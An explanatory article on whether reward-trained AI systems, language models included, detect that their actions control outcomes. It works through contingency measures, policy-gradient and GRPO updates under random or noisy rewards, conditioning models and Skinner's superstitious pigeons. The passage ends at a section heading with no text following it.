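# Do trained AI systems detect whether their actions control outcomes when feedback is random?

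## What it means for an action to control an outcome

An action controls an outcome when changing the action changes how likely the outcome is. For example, a person who can press a lever has some control over a light if the light comes on more often after a press than without one. If it comes on equally often either way, the person has no control over it, even if many presses happen to coincide with the light.

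AI systems can be in the same position. Developers train many of them, including language models, by letting the system act and then giving it a numerical reward, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Normally the reward depends on what the system did. A faulty grader can weaken that dependence, and an experimenter can deliberately remove it while still giving rewards. Whether the system registers the difference is an open question, partly because "registering" it can mean several things.

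### Measuring contingency

The standard measure is contingency, written ΔP: the probability of the outcome after the action, minus its probability without the action. It comes from four counts, which Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, label a to d. For the lever, a counts presses followed by light, b presses followed by darkness, c lights that came on without a press, and d the occasions with neither. Then

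ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here are two levers, each with 100 presses and 100 occasions when nobody touched it.

| | Light on | Light off | Share with light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1, pressed | 90 (a) | 10 (b) | .9 |
| Lever 1, not pressed | 10 (c) | 90 (d) | .1 |
| Lever 2, pressed | 70 (a) | 30 (b) | .7 |
| Lever 2, not pressed | 70 (c) | 30 (d) | .7 |

ΔP is .9 − .1 = .8 for Lever 1 and .7 − .7 = 0 for Lever 2. The probabilities for Lever 1 come from an experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), in which a small language model playing a button game received a reward with probability .9 when it gave one particular pair of answers and .1 when it gave any other.

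Lever 2 is misleading because the light came on after 70 of 100 presses, so anyone who watches only the presses sees a lever that mostly works. *From helplessness to controllability* distinguishes contiguity from contingency by how many probabilities a learner has to track. Contiguity, the pairing of act and outcome, requires only the probability of the outcome given the act, while contingency also requires the probability of the outcome without the act. People who see data like Lever 2's often report an effect anyway, an error psychologists call the illusion of control when the supposed cause is the person's own behaviour.

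ΔP can also be negative. If a light comes on 60% of the time when nobody presses the lever and never after a press, ΔP is −.6. The person at the lever still has considerable control, because they can make the light more likely by not pressing. When there are more than two actions, a person has no control if the outcome is equally likely after each action.

A learner can observe a nonzero contingency even when the true contingency is zero. If someone presses Lever 2 twenty times and leaves it alone twenty times, the standard error of the measured difference is √(.7 × .3 × (1/20 + 1/20)), or about .145, so an apparent ΔP of .15 in either direction is common. Someone who presses on every trial has no c or d, which leaves ΔP undefined. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* let participants choose on each trial whether to give a patient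 a drug, and its analysis of experienced contingency had to exclude everyone who had always or never given it. ΔP is also undefined for a trained system whose behaviour has settled on one action.

### Control in a given state

A robot arm can move an object on a table only when it can touch the object. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) therefore defines control separately for each state, meaning the full situation at one moment. An agent controls an outcome in a given state if the outcome statistically depends on the action in that state when an intervention sets the actions. An intervention replaces whatever normally produces the action with an outside rule, which for this definition must give every available action some chance.

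Both halves of the definition are necessary. It has to include the state because pooling trials from different states can hide control. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Over many trials, with the lamp lit beforehand half the time, it ends up lit after half the presses and half the non-presses, so the pooled ΔP is zero. But pressing the button completely controls the lamp in each state, with a ΔP of +1 when the lamp starts off and −1 when it starts on.

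An action and an outcome that share a cause can be correlated even when the action has no effect, so testing for control can require intervention. Suppose a light runs on a timer and is on at 90% of evening checks and 10% of daytime checks. The lever next to it isn't connected to anything, but the occupant also presses it at 90% of evening checks and 10% of daytime checks. With equally many checks of each kind, the light is on after .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = 82% of presses and .1 × .9 + .9 × .1 = 18% of non-presses, so ΔP is .64 even though the lever does nothing. Calculating ΔP separately for evening and daytime gives zero. Someone who doesn't know the time of day can instead flip a coin to decide when to press, and the light will then be on after 50% of both presses and non-presses.

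Seitzer and colleagues prove, assuming their causal model is right, that if the outcome depends on the action under any one intervention, the agent has control in that state. Independence shows that the agent lacks control only if the intervention gave every action a nonzero probability. A person who always presses again, for example, can't establish that pressing has no effect, because they never see what happens when they don't press.

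They also turn the definition into a quantity, the conditional mutual information between action and outcome:

I(S′; A | S = s) = the average over actions a of KL( P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) )

S′ is what comes next, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares what happens after a specific action with what happens on average over all actions. If a coin flip decides each press, Lever 1 scores about .53 bits out of a possible 1, and Lever 2 scores 0, which means no control.

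Under this definition, an arm that is next to the object and moves away from it still counts as having control, because another movement would have pushed the object. Control is a property of the situation, so it can't be attributed to any single action. Similarly, leaving a working lever alone determines whether the light comes on, just as pulling it does.

### Learning from reward and from examples

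In reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the probability of choosing each action in each state. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation, in which training aims to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When the reward comes only at the end, it is often easier to treat the whole answer as one action.

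In supervised learning, each input comes with a target output, and training makes that target more probable whether or not the learner would ever have produced it. Reinforcement learning, according to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), can reward only actions that the agent takes. The target in supervised learning also stays the same whatever the learner outputs. The question of whether actions control outcomes can still arise in supervised learning, but only within the data, for instance when the examples record someone else's actions and what followed them.

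Much recent training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and pays 1 or 0. The raw reward usually goes through one more step before it changes the model. What drives the update is the advantage, meaning how much better an action's reward was than some reference level. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method, the model produces several answers to the same question, and the reference is the group's mean. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty graders, give the formula:

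advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With eight answers and two rewards, the mean is .25 and the standard deviation about .43. The two paid answers get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the other six about −.58 each, and the update pushes the probability of the former up and of the latter down. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

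This formula uses only the eight rewards. If random rewards happened to go to the same two answers, the eight advantages would be the same, and so would the update. Any difference between earned and random rewards can therefore appear only over many updates.

### Random, noisy and wrong-target reward

ΔP applies directly to a language model in training if the action is giving the correct answer and the outcome is receiving a reward of 1. A sound checker rewards every correct answer and no wrong one, so ΔP is 1. Rewards can depart from this in quite different ways, and calling them all "bad feedback" obscures differences that matter here.

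*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers at random, giving each one a reward of 1 with probability .5 regardless of its content. Correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded, so ΔP for correctness was zero. It was also zero for every other property of the answer, such as its length or language.

Noisy reward follows the answer part of the time. Gupta and Joshi's simplest example is a checker that compares text strings and may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺, so

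ΔP = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Gupta and Joshi call this quantity J, after Youden's index, but the calculation is the same as in the lever example. They report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, which gives a ΔP of about .90. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a ΔP of about .50.

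These figures are based on a model in which the checker flips the true reward at random with fixed probabilities, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But the string-matching checker rejects "0.5" every time. ΔP always depends on how the actions are grouped. The checker's reward looks noisy if answers are grouped by correctness, but the contingency is perfect if they are grouped by whether they match the key character for character. A learner could therefore just start writing fractions. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer that the model can learn to produce or avoid.

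Wrong-target reward depends reliably on the model's answer, but the rewarded answer is wrong. In another of their conditions, Shao and colleagues found a model's most common answer to each question, kept the questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded only answers that matched it. ΔP is 1 for producing that wrong answer and negative for producing the correct one. The model has as much control over its reward as it would under a perfect checker, so if it learns the wrong answers, it has responded to a real contingency.

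An experiment's description does not always show whether the reward depended on the model's answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the answer keys for some questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer and described the result as noise. It is noise across the whole dataset, since correct answers are rewarded on some questions and not on others. But the key for each question is fixed, so the model's answer still determines the reward. When a Llama model was trained on mathematics problems, its training reward rose along nearly the same curve however many keys were corrupted. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was fitting the wrong answers.

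### Four meanings of "detecting" contingency

The most direct test of whether a learner detects control is whether it comes to do more of what works and stops doing what doesn't. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) let volunteers choose whether to press a space bar in hidden one-second slots, for rewards of 25 pence. When pressing earned a reward with probability .6 and not pressing earned nothing, healthy volunteers pressed in 62% of slots. When not pressing also earned a reward with probability .6, they pressed in 29%. A press was worth the same in both cases, so they were responding to the change in the probability of a reward without pressing.

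Vaghi and colleagues also asked the same people to rate how far pressing caused the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 56 in the first case and about 10 in the second. Researchers can ask a language model the same kind of question.

A third meaning concerns prediction inside the system. Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an object's next position from the state and the robot's action, and used it to calculate how much the action mattered. On a simulated pick-and-place task this separated states with control from states without it almost perfectly, scoring .97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. (The correct labels on that task came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can travel in one step, so the figure is only as good as the rule.)

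Finally, control may affect later learning. Schulz compared copies of one language model whose rewards had depended on their answers with yoked copies, which received the same rewards whatever they answered. The copies that had had control learned a new task faster. Such an effect is stored in the model's weights and may not show in its current answers.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests depend on different parts of the system. The GRPO update can change behaviour by raising the probability of highly rewarded answers, without needing to predict what an answer will lead to. A system can also detect its influence without acting on it. Seitzer and colleagues' network could detect where the robot had influence, but the robot used this information only because the researchers built the measure into its training, for example as a bonus for reaching those states.

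People's behaviour can differ from their judgement of cause and effect. Vaghi and colleagues ran their task with 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 27 healthy volunteers. Where pressing made only a modest difference (a ΔP of .3), the patients pressed more than the volunteers did, though their ratings of cause and effect were intact. At a ΔP of zero the patients also pressed more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pressing the bar cost nothing, so a person who knew it had no effect lost no money by pressing it, and behaviour alone would have been a poor guide to what that person knew.

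Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma 2 language models playing a game in which they chose among buttons with unknown payoffs. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, 64% of the actions were greedy, meaning the model chose the best-paying button among those it had already tried. The reasoning was about how to play the game, which is not quite the same as judging whether the buttons have any effect.

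A change in policy after training is also weak evidence that the learner detected a contingency, unless the same training without the contingency fails to produce that change. Random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves for its setup. But some of the models trained on random reward in that study became much more accurate, depending on the starting model and the prompt.

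## The view that learning from reward detects control

One view is that a system trained on reward detects control automatically, because rewards that arrive whatever it does cancel out over the course of learning, and only the difference its actions make changes its behaviour. The system would then need no separate way of detecting whether its actions matter. Support for this view comes from the mathematics of learning rules, experiments on people, and theorems about what a competent agent must have learned.

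### Why free rewards cancel out

Suppose a learner presses a lever with probability p on each trial and gets a reward of 1 whenever the light comes on. The simplest policy-gradient method (GRPO belongs to the same family) adjusts one number, θ, which sets p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After each trial, it changes θ in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. That slope is 1 − p after a press and −p after a non-press, so a rewarded press raises p, a rewarded non-press lowers it, and an unrewarded trial leaves it unchanged.

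Write P₁ for the probability of reward after a press and P₀ for the probability without one. Averaging over the two actions gives

average change in θ ∝ p · P₁ · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · P₀ · (−p) = p(1 − p)(P₁ − P₀) = p(1 − p)ΔP

Lever 1 from earlier has a ΔP of .8. When p = .5, rewarded presses make up 45% of its trials and add .5 each, for a total of .225. Rewarded non-presses make up 5% of trials and subtract .5 each, for a total of −.025, so the sum is .2. With Lever 2, where ΔP is zero, rewarded presses and rewarded non-presses each make up 35% of trials, so their contributions of .175 and −.175 cancel. If the learning rate is .1, one trial with Lever 1 moves p from .5 to about .505 on average, while Lever 2 produces no average change.

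So the learner changes on average only if its action affects the reward. A single learner can still drift, since its individual updates aren't zero. Subtracting a reference level b from every reward, as methods based on advantage do, doesn't change the average update, because the two terms it adds, −p(1 − p)b and +p(1 − p)b, cancel. GRPO with random reward gives a similar result. Every answer in a group is equally likely to be rewarded, so its average advantage is zero whatever it contains. This result ignores clipping, which limits how much one update may reward a change in a token's probability.

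The update also averages zero for the disconnected lever whose light runs on a timer, even though the lever's pooled ΔP is .64, if a policy-gradient learner has the occupant's habits and can see the time of day. In the evening, when a press and the light each have a probability of .9, rewarded presses make up 81% of checks and add .1 each, while rewarded non-presses make up 9% and subtract .9 each, so the two cancel. Daytime checks cancel in the same way. This happens because the learner picks its action at random once it has seen the state, though with unequal probabilities.

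But when updates average zero, the learner stores no record that it lacks control. A value learner, which stores an average reward for each action and prefers the action with the higher one, ends up with .7 for both actions on Lever 2. A value learner that started with both values at .7 and never touched the lever stores the same numbers. Similarly, a policy of p = .5 is the same before training as after thousands of trials whose updates cancelled out. A lasting effect of past control, such as the faster later learning that Schulz reported, would require some other change in the model.

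### The same subtraction in a model of conditioning

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, published in 1972 as a model of animal conditioning, arrives at ΔP in a different way. It gives each cue a weight and predicts the outcome by adding up the weights of the cues that are present. After each trial, it changes each of those weights by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, which is the outcome minus the prediction. Pressing the lever can be one cue, and the room can be another, a background cue that is present on every trial.

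Learning settles when the errors average zero both with and without a press:

background weight = P₀

background weight + action weight = P₁

Subtracting the first line from the second gives an action weight of P₁ − P₀, which is ΔP. The background weight accounts for the lights that would have come on anyway.

Without a background cue, a trial with no press has no cues, so it can't change any weight. The action's weight then settles at P₁.

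| | Background weight | Action weight | Action weight without a background cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 (ΔP = .8) | .1 | .8 | .9 |
| Lever 2 (ΔP = 0) | .7 | 0 | .7 |

A learner of the second kind assigns a value of .7 to a useless lever and .9 to a good one. It tracks only contiguity, and it detects contingency only if one extra cue is present.

Even with that cue, the rule produces a temporary illusion of control before it reaches the right answer. Suppose both weights start at zero, the learner presses Lever 2 on half the trials, and each update corrects a tenth of the error. The action's average weight rises to about .2 after about 16 trials, then falls, but is still about .05 after 100. If the learner presses on every trial, the two cues always appear together and share the credit equally, so the action permanently keeps a weight of .35. The rule also does worse than the policy gradient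 on the timer. With only the background and the action as cues, it settles at .64 for the disconnected lever, and it reaches zero only if the time of day is added as a cue.

### People who track correlations closely

People often report control that they don't have, and psychologists have often attributed this to insensitivity to contingency and flattering beliefs about oneself. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) argued in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* that the same errors could come from being very sensitive to contingency, because someone who notices weak correlations between their actions and events will also notice the ones that arise by chance.

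In one experiment, 48 adults moved one hand in a circle, out of sight, while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed the hand on half of the 300 trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the rest. Participants knew that the two kinds of trial were equally common, and after each trial they judged whether they had controlled the dot. They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they didn't.

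Participants were more likely to claim control the more closely the dot happened to match the hand, and this held when the analysis used only the trials without control, where every such claim was false. Yon and colleagues then compared two models of the decision. In the first, only the match between hand and dot pushed participants towards claiming control. The second added a bias towards claiming control regardless of the evidence. The first model's simulated errors accounted for 66.5% of the variation between participants in how strong the illusion was, and adding the second model's raised this only to 66.9%.

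This is good evidence that people track the relationship between what they do and what happens, but it doesn't show that tracking explains the whole illusion. When Yon and colleagues simulated answers using only each participant's sensitivity to correlation, the simulated answers showed a much weaker tendency to claim control than the real ones (−.22 against −.71, where lower means more illusion). They claim only that illusions can arise this way. Some of the matching on trials without control probably wasn't due to chance, because the replayed movements were circles that participants had made under the same instructions. Participants also judged control without any reward to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that reward produces this tracking.

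### What a competent agent must have learned

Another argument is that doing well enough across enough situations may require an agent to learn what its actions do, however it is trained. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind make versions of this argument precise.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. They assumed that the agent still chooses well after any of a large set of changes to the environment, and that it knows which change has occurred. Each change sets or shifts some variable from outside. Their example is a doctor who must make good decisions, without first experimenting, after moving to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment.

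They proved that, for almost all such problems, someone who knew only the agent's decisions could work out the causal structure of everything that affects the payoff. The method is to mix two changes in varying proportions and find the proportion at which the best decision switches. Enough of these proportions determine the underlying probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

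This result doesn't yet cover control over outcomes, because Richens and Everitt simplified the proof by assuming that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that the payoff depends on. That assumption holds for diagnosing a patient, but not for pressing a lever to turn on a light that earns a reward. They expect the result to extend to cases like the lever but did not prove it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with actions that do change the environment. Their agent sees the full state, and the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities and no state that is permanently out of reach. The agent can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, and on every one it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem is that the agent's choices determine the probability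 P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To see why, suppose the agent will press the lever 100 times and can choose between two goals, getting more than k lights or getting at most k. A good agent facing Lever 2 chooses the first goal when k is well below 70 and the second when k is well above it. We can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, without asking it for an estimate.

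For the two levers, with n = 101 and δ = .1, the bound puts each probability for Lever 2 within about .07 of the true value, so the recovered ΔP lies between −.14 and .14. For Lever 1, the recovered ΔP is at least .71. An agent this competent must have learned enough to tell the levers apart, at least in the sense that its choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model for planning or knows anything in a deeper sense.

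They also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The models inferred from the agents' choices were still fairly accurate, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result depends mainly on the assumption about many goals, which does not hold for an agent trained in one narrow task. Richens and colleagues proved that for agents that pursue only immediate results, even optimal choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. If such an agent presses Lever 1, an observer learns only that pressing is at least as good as not pressing. An optimal agent might also press Lever 2 every time, because pressing it is no worse than not pressing it.

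Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and perform well only on average. The proof rests on a formula for the share of attainable reward that an agent loses when it chooses between two actions:

share lost = probability of choosing the worse action × (difference between the two success rates / the higher success rate)

If an agent presses Lever 1 only 60% of the time, it loses .4 × .8/.9, or about 36% of what it could have earned. It loses nothing with Lever 2, however often it presses. Training for high reward therefore forces an agent to respond to a lever that works, but can't force it to learn that another lever is useless, unless a different goal depends on that fact. Nayebi says more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals don't depend on.

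A policy for one task contains some information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for any non-constant reward contains n log m bits of this information, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. For a lamp that is on or off, with a button to press or leave alone, that is 2 bits. This is enough to specify a best action for each state, but a full model of the lamp would need four probabilities.

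Narrow training can also produce behaviour that looks as if the agent knows what its actions do. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how reinforcement learning agents learn correlations that exist only because of their own routine. In its example, a person flips the light switch when leaving a room without checking whether the light is on. This works as long as the light is always on at that point. If something disrupts the person's routine and the light is already off, the habit can turn it on.

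### When an action stops mattering

Psychologists use contingency degradation to test whether an animal or person is sensitive to control. They first give a reward only after a particular action, then give it whether or not the action occurs. Subjects usually shift away from the action less, or more slowly, if they were trained extensively beforehand.

Suppose a learner has come to press Lever 1 with probability .95, and the experimenter swaps in Lever 2. ΔP is now zero and the free rewards still cancel out, so the average policy-gradient update is zero and the learner has no tendency to stop pressing. The healthy volunteers in Vaghi and colleagues' task did press less when ΔP was zero, even though pressing was free. Either they counted the effort against pressing, or they were doing something that this update doesn't do.

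If each press carries a small penalty, the learner does stop pressing, though slowly if it has already had a lot of training. A penalty of .1 makes the average change −.1 × p(1 − p), which is about −.0048 at p = .95 and −.0010 at p = .99, so the stronger habit weakens about five times as slowly at first.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, simulated the effect in an artificial agent with two neural networks. The first network chooses the actions and learns from reward. The second, which is constrained to stay simple, learns to imitate the first and comes to encode the agent's habits. Training penalizes the first network for departing from the second.

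In the first phase, pressing a lever earned a reward of 1 half the time, and an alternative called leisure always earned 0.1. This phase lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, depending on the run. Moskovitz and colleagues then changed the rewards and, after a further 750 trials, measured how often the agent still pressed the lever. It pressed more often when the first phase had been longer. They attribute this to the imitating network, which becomes strongly biased towards pressing with longer training, so that the penalty holds the first network to the old behaviour. Removing the imitating network weakened the effect.

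The rewards were changed in two ways. In the omission version, pressing earned nothing and leisure earned .1 or 1.1 with equal probability, so not pressing brought the larger reward. The contingency-degradation version is less clear, because the main text describes rewards that arrive independently of the action, but according to the methods section, pressing earned nothing and leisure still earned .1. The procedure in the methods section is closer to extinction, in which the reward stops.

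The discrepancy may matter less than it seems. If the old reward had arrived half the time after either action, pressing would have earned .5 on average and leisure .6. Pressing is worse by .1 in both cases, so the average push against it, for a given p, is the same. But the networks of Moskovitz and colleagues also receive the previous reward as an input, so a sudden drop to almost no reward gives them a clue that they would lack if free rewards stayed plentiful. A simulation in which the free rewards continue could therefore give different results.

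A more recent paper, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), proposes studying compulsive behaviour by comparing an AI agent after brief and extended training. If the agent's problem is a deficit in goal-directed control, the paper predicts similar insensitivity after both, along with impaired knowledge of which outcome each response earns. That knowledge covers only part of contingency, because an agent could know that pressing the lever earns a reward without having learned that the reward would come anyway.

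## The view that reward strengthens whatever came before it

Another view is that reward strengthens whatever a learner did just before it, whether or not that behaviour caused the reward. A single learner could then develop a firm habit that has no effect on its rewards, even though the effects of free rewards cancel out on average. The idea comes from experiments on pigeons, and the mathematics of a simple learning rule supports part of it.

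### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described giving each of eight hungry pigeons five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, regardless of what it was doing. Six birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. None of these movements had been noticeable before the feedings began.

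Skinner argued that a bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food appears. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the behaviour further. Longer gaps strengthen it less because the bird repeats the movement many times without food. On this account, only the order and timing of behaviour and reward matter.

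His best evidence came from a bird that developed a sideways hop. When he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping. The hop came back when he restarted the timed feedings. But after the hop faded a second time and the feedings resumed, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never returned. The cage and the schedule were the same as before, so chance is a natural explanation for the change.

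Skinner added the qualification that pigeons behave in fairly regular ways after eating, so food delivered every 15 seconds tends to reward whatever they usually do 15 seconds after a meal. The food and the behaviour can therefore be correlated even though the behaviour has no effect on when the food arrives, as with the disconnected lever whose light runs on a timer.

### What later observers saw

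Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded much more. They fed four pigeons regardless of behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, in daily sessions of 64 feedings. An observer pressed buttons to log what each bird did each second between feedings. Some birds had more than 130 sessions.

The birds' behaviour settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they turned, flapped or moved along the wall. These activities varied from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval, each bird switched to one activity and usually kept it up until the food came. For all four birds, this activity eventually became pecking the wall that held the food opening.

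The birds' switch to pecking is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, and this behaviour also coincided with food most often. If reward strengthens whatever it follows, they should have kept doing it. Instead they abruptly stopped and began to peck. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having pecked in none of the first seven.

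Staddon and Simmelhag favoured an explanation called stimulus substitution, in which a signal for food comes to trigger the behaviour that food itself triggers. Pigeons peck at food, and here the signal was the time since the last feeding. They also cited an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Accidental reward can't easily explain that pecking. But Staddon and Simmelhag didn't think substitution covered every case. For example, other researchers had obtained key pecking by reducing electric shocks, and shock isn't known to trigger pecking as food does.

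Their birds had clearly learned when food was likely, which they could do without knowing whether pecking produced it. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds always had to wait several more. Two birds pecked less at about that time, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found problems with both explanations. In their first experiment, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds in a larger chamber. Within two days, all four were behaving almost identically, often circling away from the hopper after eating and then bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and bumping the hopper wall with their breasts. This uniformity seemed to rule out accident, and simple substitution didn't fit because no bird ever pecked the wall. They concluded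 that frequent feeding triggers parts of the pigeon's natural search for food. When they put the hopper in the middle of a large chamber's floor, birds circled it much as they do when foraging on the ground.

Skinner stood by his observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, saying that he had repeated it many times, often in lectures, and that the ritual's form is unpredictable. The later studies challenge the unpredictability of the rituals more than their existence.

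People also respond to the prospect of reward in ways that don't depend on what the response achieves. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* found that a prospective reward biased people towards responding rather than holding back, and that this bias was stronger when they had less control over the reward. Its explanation is that when actions make little difference, a predictor that ignores them is simpler and loses little accuracy. If that is right, it is another reason not to judge what people know about their control from their behaviour alone.

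### How one learner drifts into a habit

A learner with no natural search for food can still acquire a useless habit by accident, whatever explains the pigeons' behavior. One example is a learner that chooses between actions A and B, with probability p of choosing A, and follows the linear reward-inaction rule. This rule raises the probability of the chosen action by a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to 1 after a reward, and changes nothing otherwise.

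Suppose the learner chooses A with probability p = .5, the step size is .1, and either action earns a reward with probability .5. On the next trial, there is a .25 chance that the learner chooses A and gets a reward, which moves p to .55, and a .25 chance that it chooses B and gets a reward, which moves p to .45. Otherwise, p stays at .5. The average change is zero because the two moves cancel, as they do in a policy gradient.

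The expected change in p is also zero at other values of p, so the more likely action has no built-in tendency to become even more likely, as it would if accidental reward worked as a feedback loop. At p = .8, the learner receives rewards for A four times as often as for B. But a reward for A raises p by only .02, to .82, while a reward for B lowers it by .08, to .72, so the changes cancel on average.

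Individual learners nevertheless move away from the middle. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at .25, when the learner is undecided, and zero when it always makes the same choice. One step from .5 to either .45 or .55 lowers it to .2475. Half of trials produce such a step, so the average after one trial is .24875, which is 99.5% of the starting value. The same calculation works for any p, step size α and reward probability r:

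average of p(1 − p) after one trial = (1 − rα²) × its previous value

With these numbers, average indecision halves about every 138 trials. After 2,000 trials, at most about one in 900 copies of the learner still has a p between .01 and .99.

This happens because p can't leave the range from 0 to 1, and the two ends are absorbing. A learner at p = 1 would never choose B, so it would never receive the reward needed to lower p. Although p never quite reaches either end, it approaches one fast enough that each learner eventually stops switching. At p = .99, the chance that a learner will ever choose B again is below 20%.

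Because the average change is zero, the starting probability also determines how many copies end at each extreme. If copies start at p = .8, their average must remain .8 even once every copy has reached 0 or 1. About 80% of copies therefore end up always choosing A, which they already favoured, and about 20% end up always choosing B.

This kind of drift makes each copy more predictable and the copies more different from each other, so researchers need to look at the copies separately to detect it. A researcher who trained only one copy would most likely see its favourite action take over and might wrongly conclude that the rewards favoured it. Averaging 1,000 copies would give .8 before and after training, which might lead someone to conclude, also wrongly, that nothing had happened. Drift can't explain why many copies would shift, on average, in the same direction.

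Drift can also make copies settle on the less rewarded action when the contingency is real but weak. If A earns a reward with probability .55 and B with probability .45, about 12% of copies that start at p = .5 with a step size of .1 settle on B, according to an approximation that treats the steps as small. Reducing the step size to .01 makes that error extremely rare. When the reward probabilities are equal, though, the smaller step only delays settling on one action, and indecision takes about 14,000 trials to halve.

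All of this depends on the learner ignoring unrewarded trials. Suppose that an unrewarded action also loses a tenth of its probability, which goes to the other action. At p = .8, the learner chooses A without reward on 40% of trials, each of which lowers p by .08, and chooses B without reward on 10%, each of which raises p by .02. The average change in p is −.03 per trial. For such a learner, p always tends back towards .5 and never becomes fixed. That fits Skinner's observation that longer waits between feedings made rituals weaker.

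The policy-gradient learner described earlier, which sets p through a number θ, is an intermediate case. Its softmax policy never assigns any action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The table compares it with reward-inaction, using a learning rate of .4 so that both rules make the same move from p = .5.

| Starting p and event | New p, reward-inaction | New p, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
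| .5, reward for A | .55 | .55 |
| .99, reward for A | .991 | .99004 |
| .99, reward for B | .891 | .985 |

The softmax learner's choice probabilities change very slowly near the extremes. Raising the probability of choosing A from .99 to .999 takes 22 rewards for A under reward-inaction, if no reward for B intervenes, and about 2,250 under the softmax rule, long enough for the softmax learner to try B about a dozen times. θ also has no end point where the learner could get stuck, so with unlimited training it would eventually come to favour the other action. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and a learner that is near an extreme when it stops will appear to have a settled habit.

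Accidental strengthening could make pigeons behave alike if they all started with the same strong tendency. If every bird starts with a .95 probability of one pattern, drift under reward-inaction would leave 95% of birds with that pattern, and four birds would all end up alike about 81% of the time. Timberlake and Lucas argued that accident couldn't make all their birds alike, but uniform behaviour is therefore weak evidence against accidental strengthening, although something else has to explain the strong initial tendency. Staddon and Simmelhag have better evidence against it. A drifting learner usually keeps the action it already favours, but all three of the birds that had favoured putting their heads in the opening gave it up.

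### When acting on a false contingency pays

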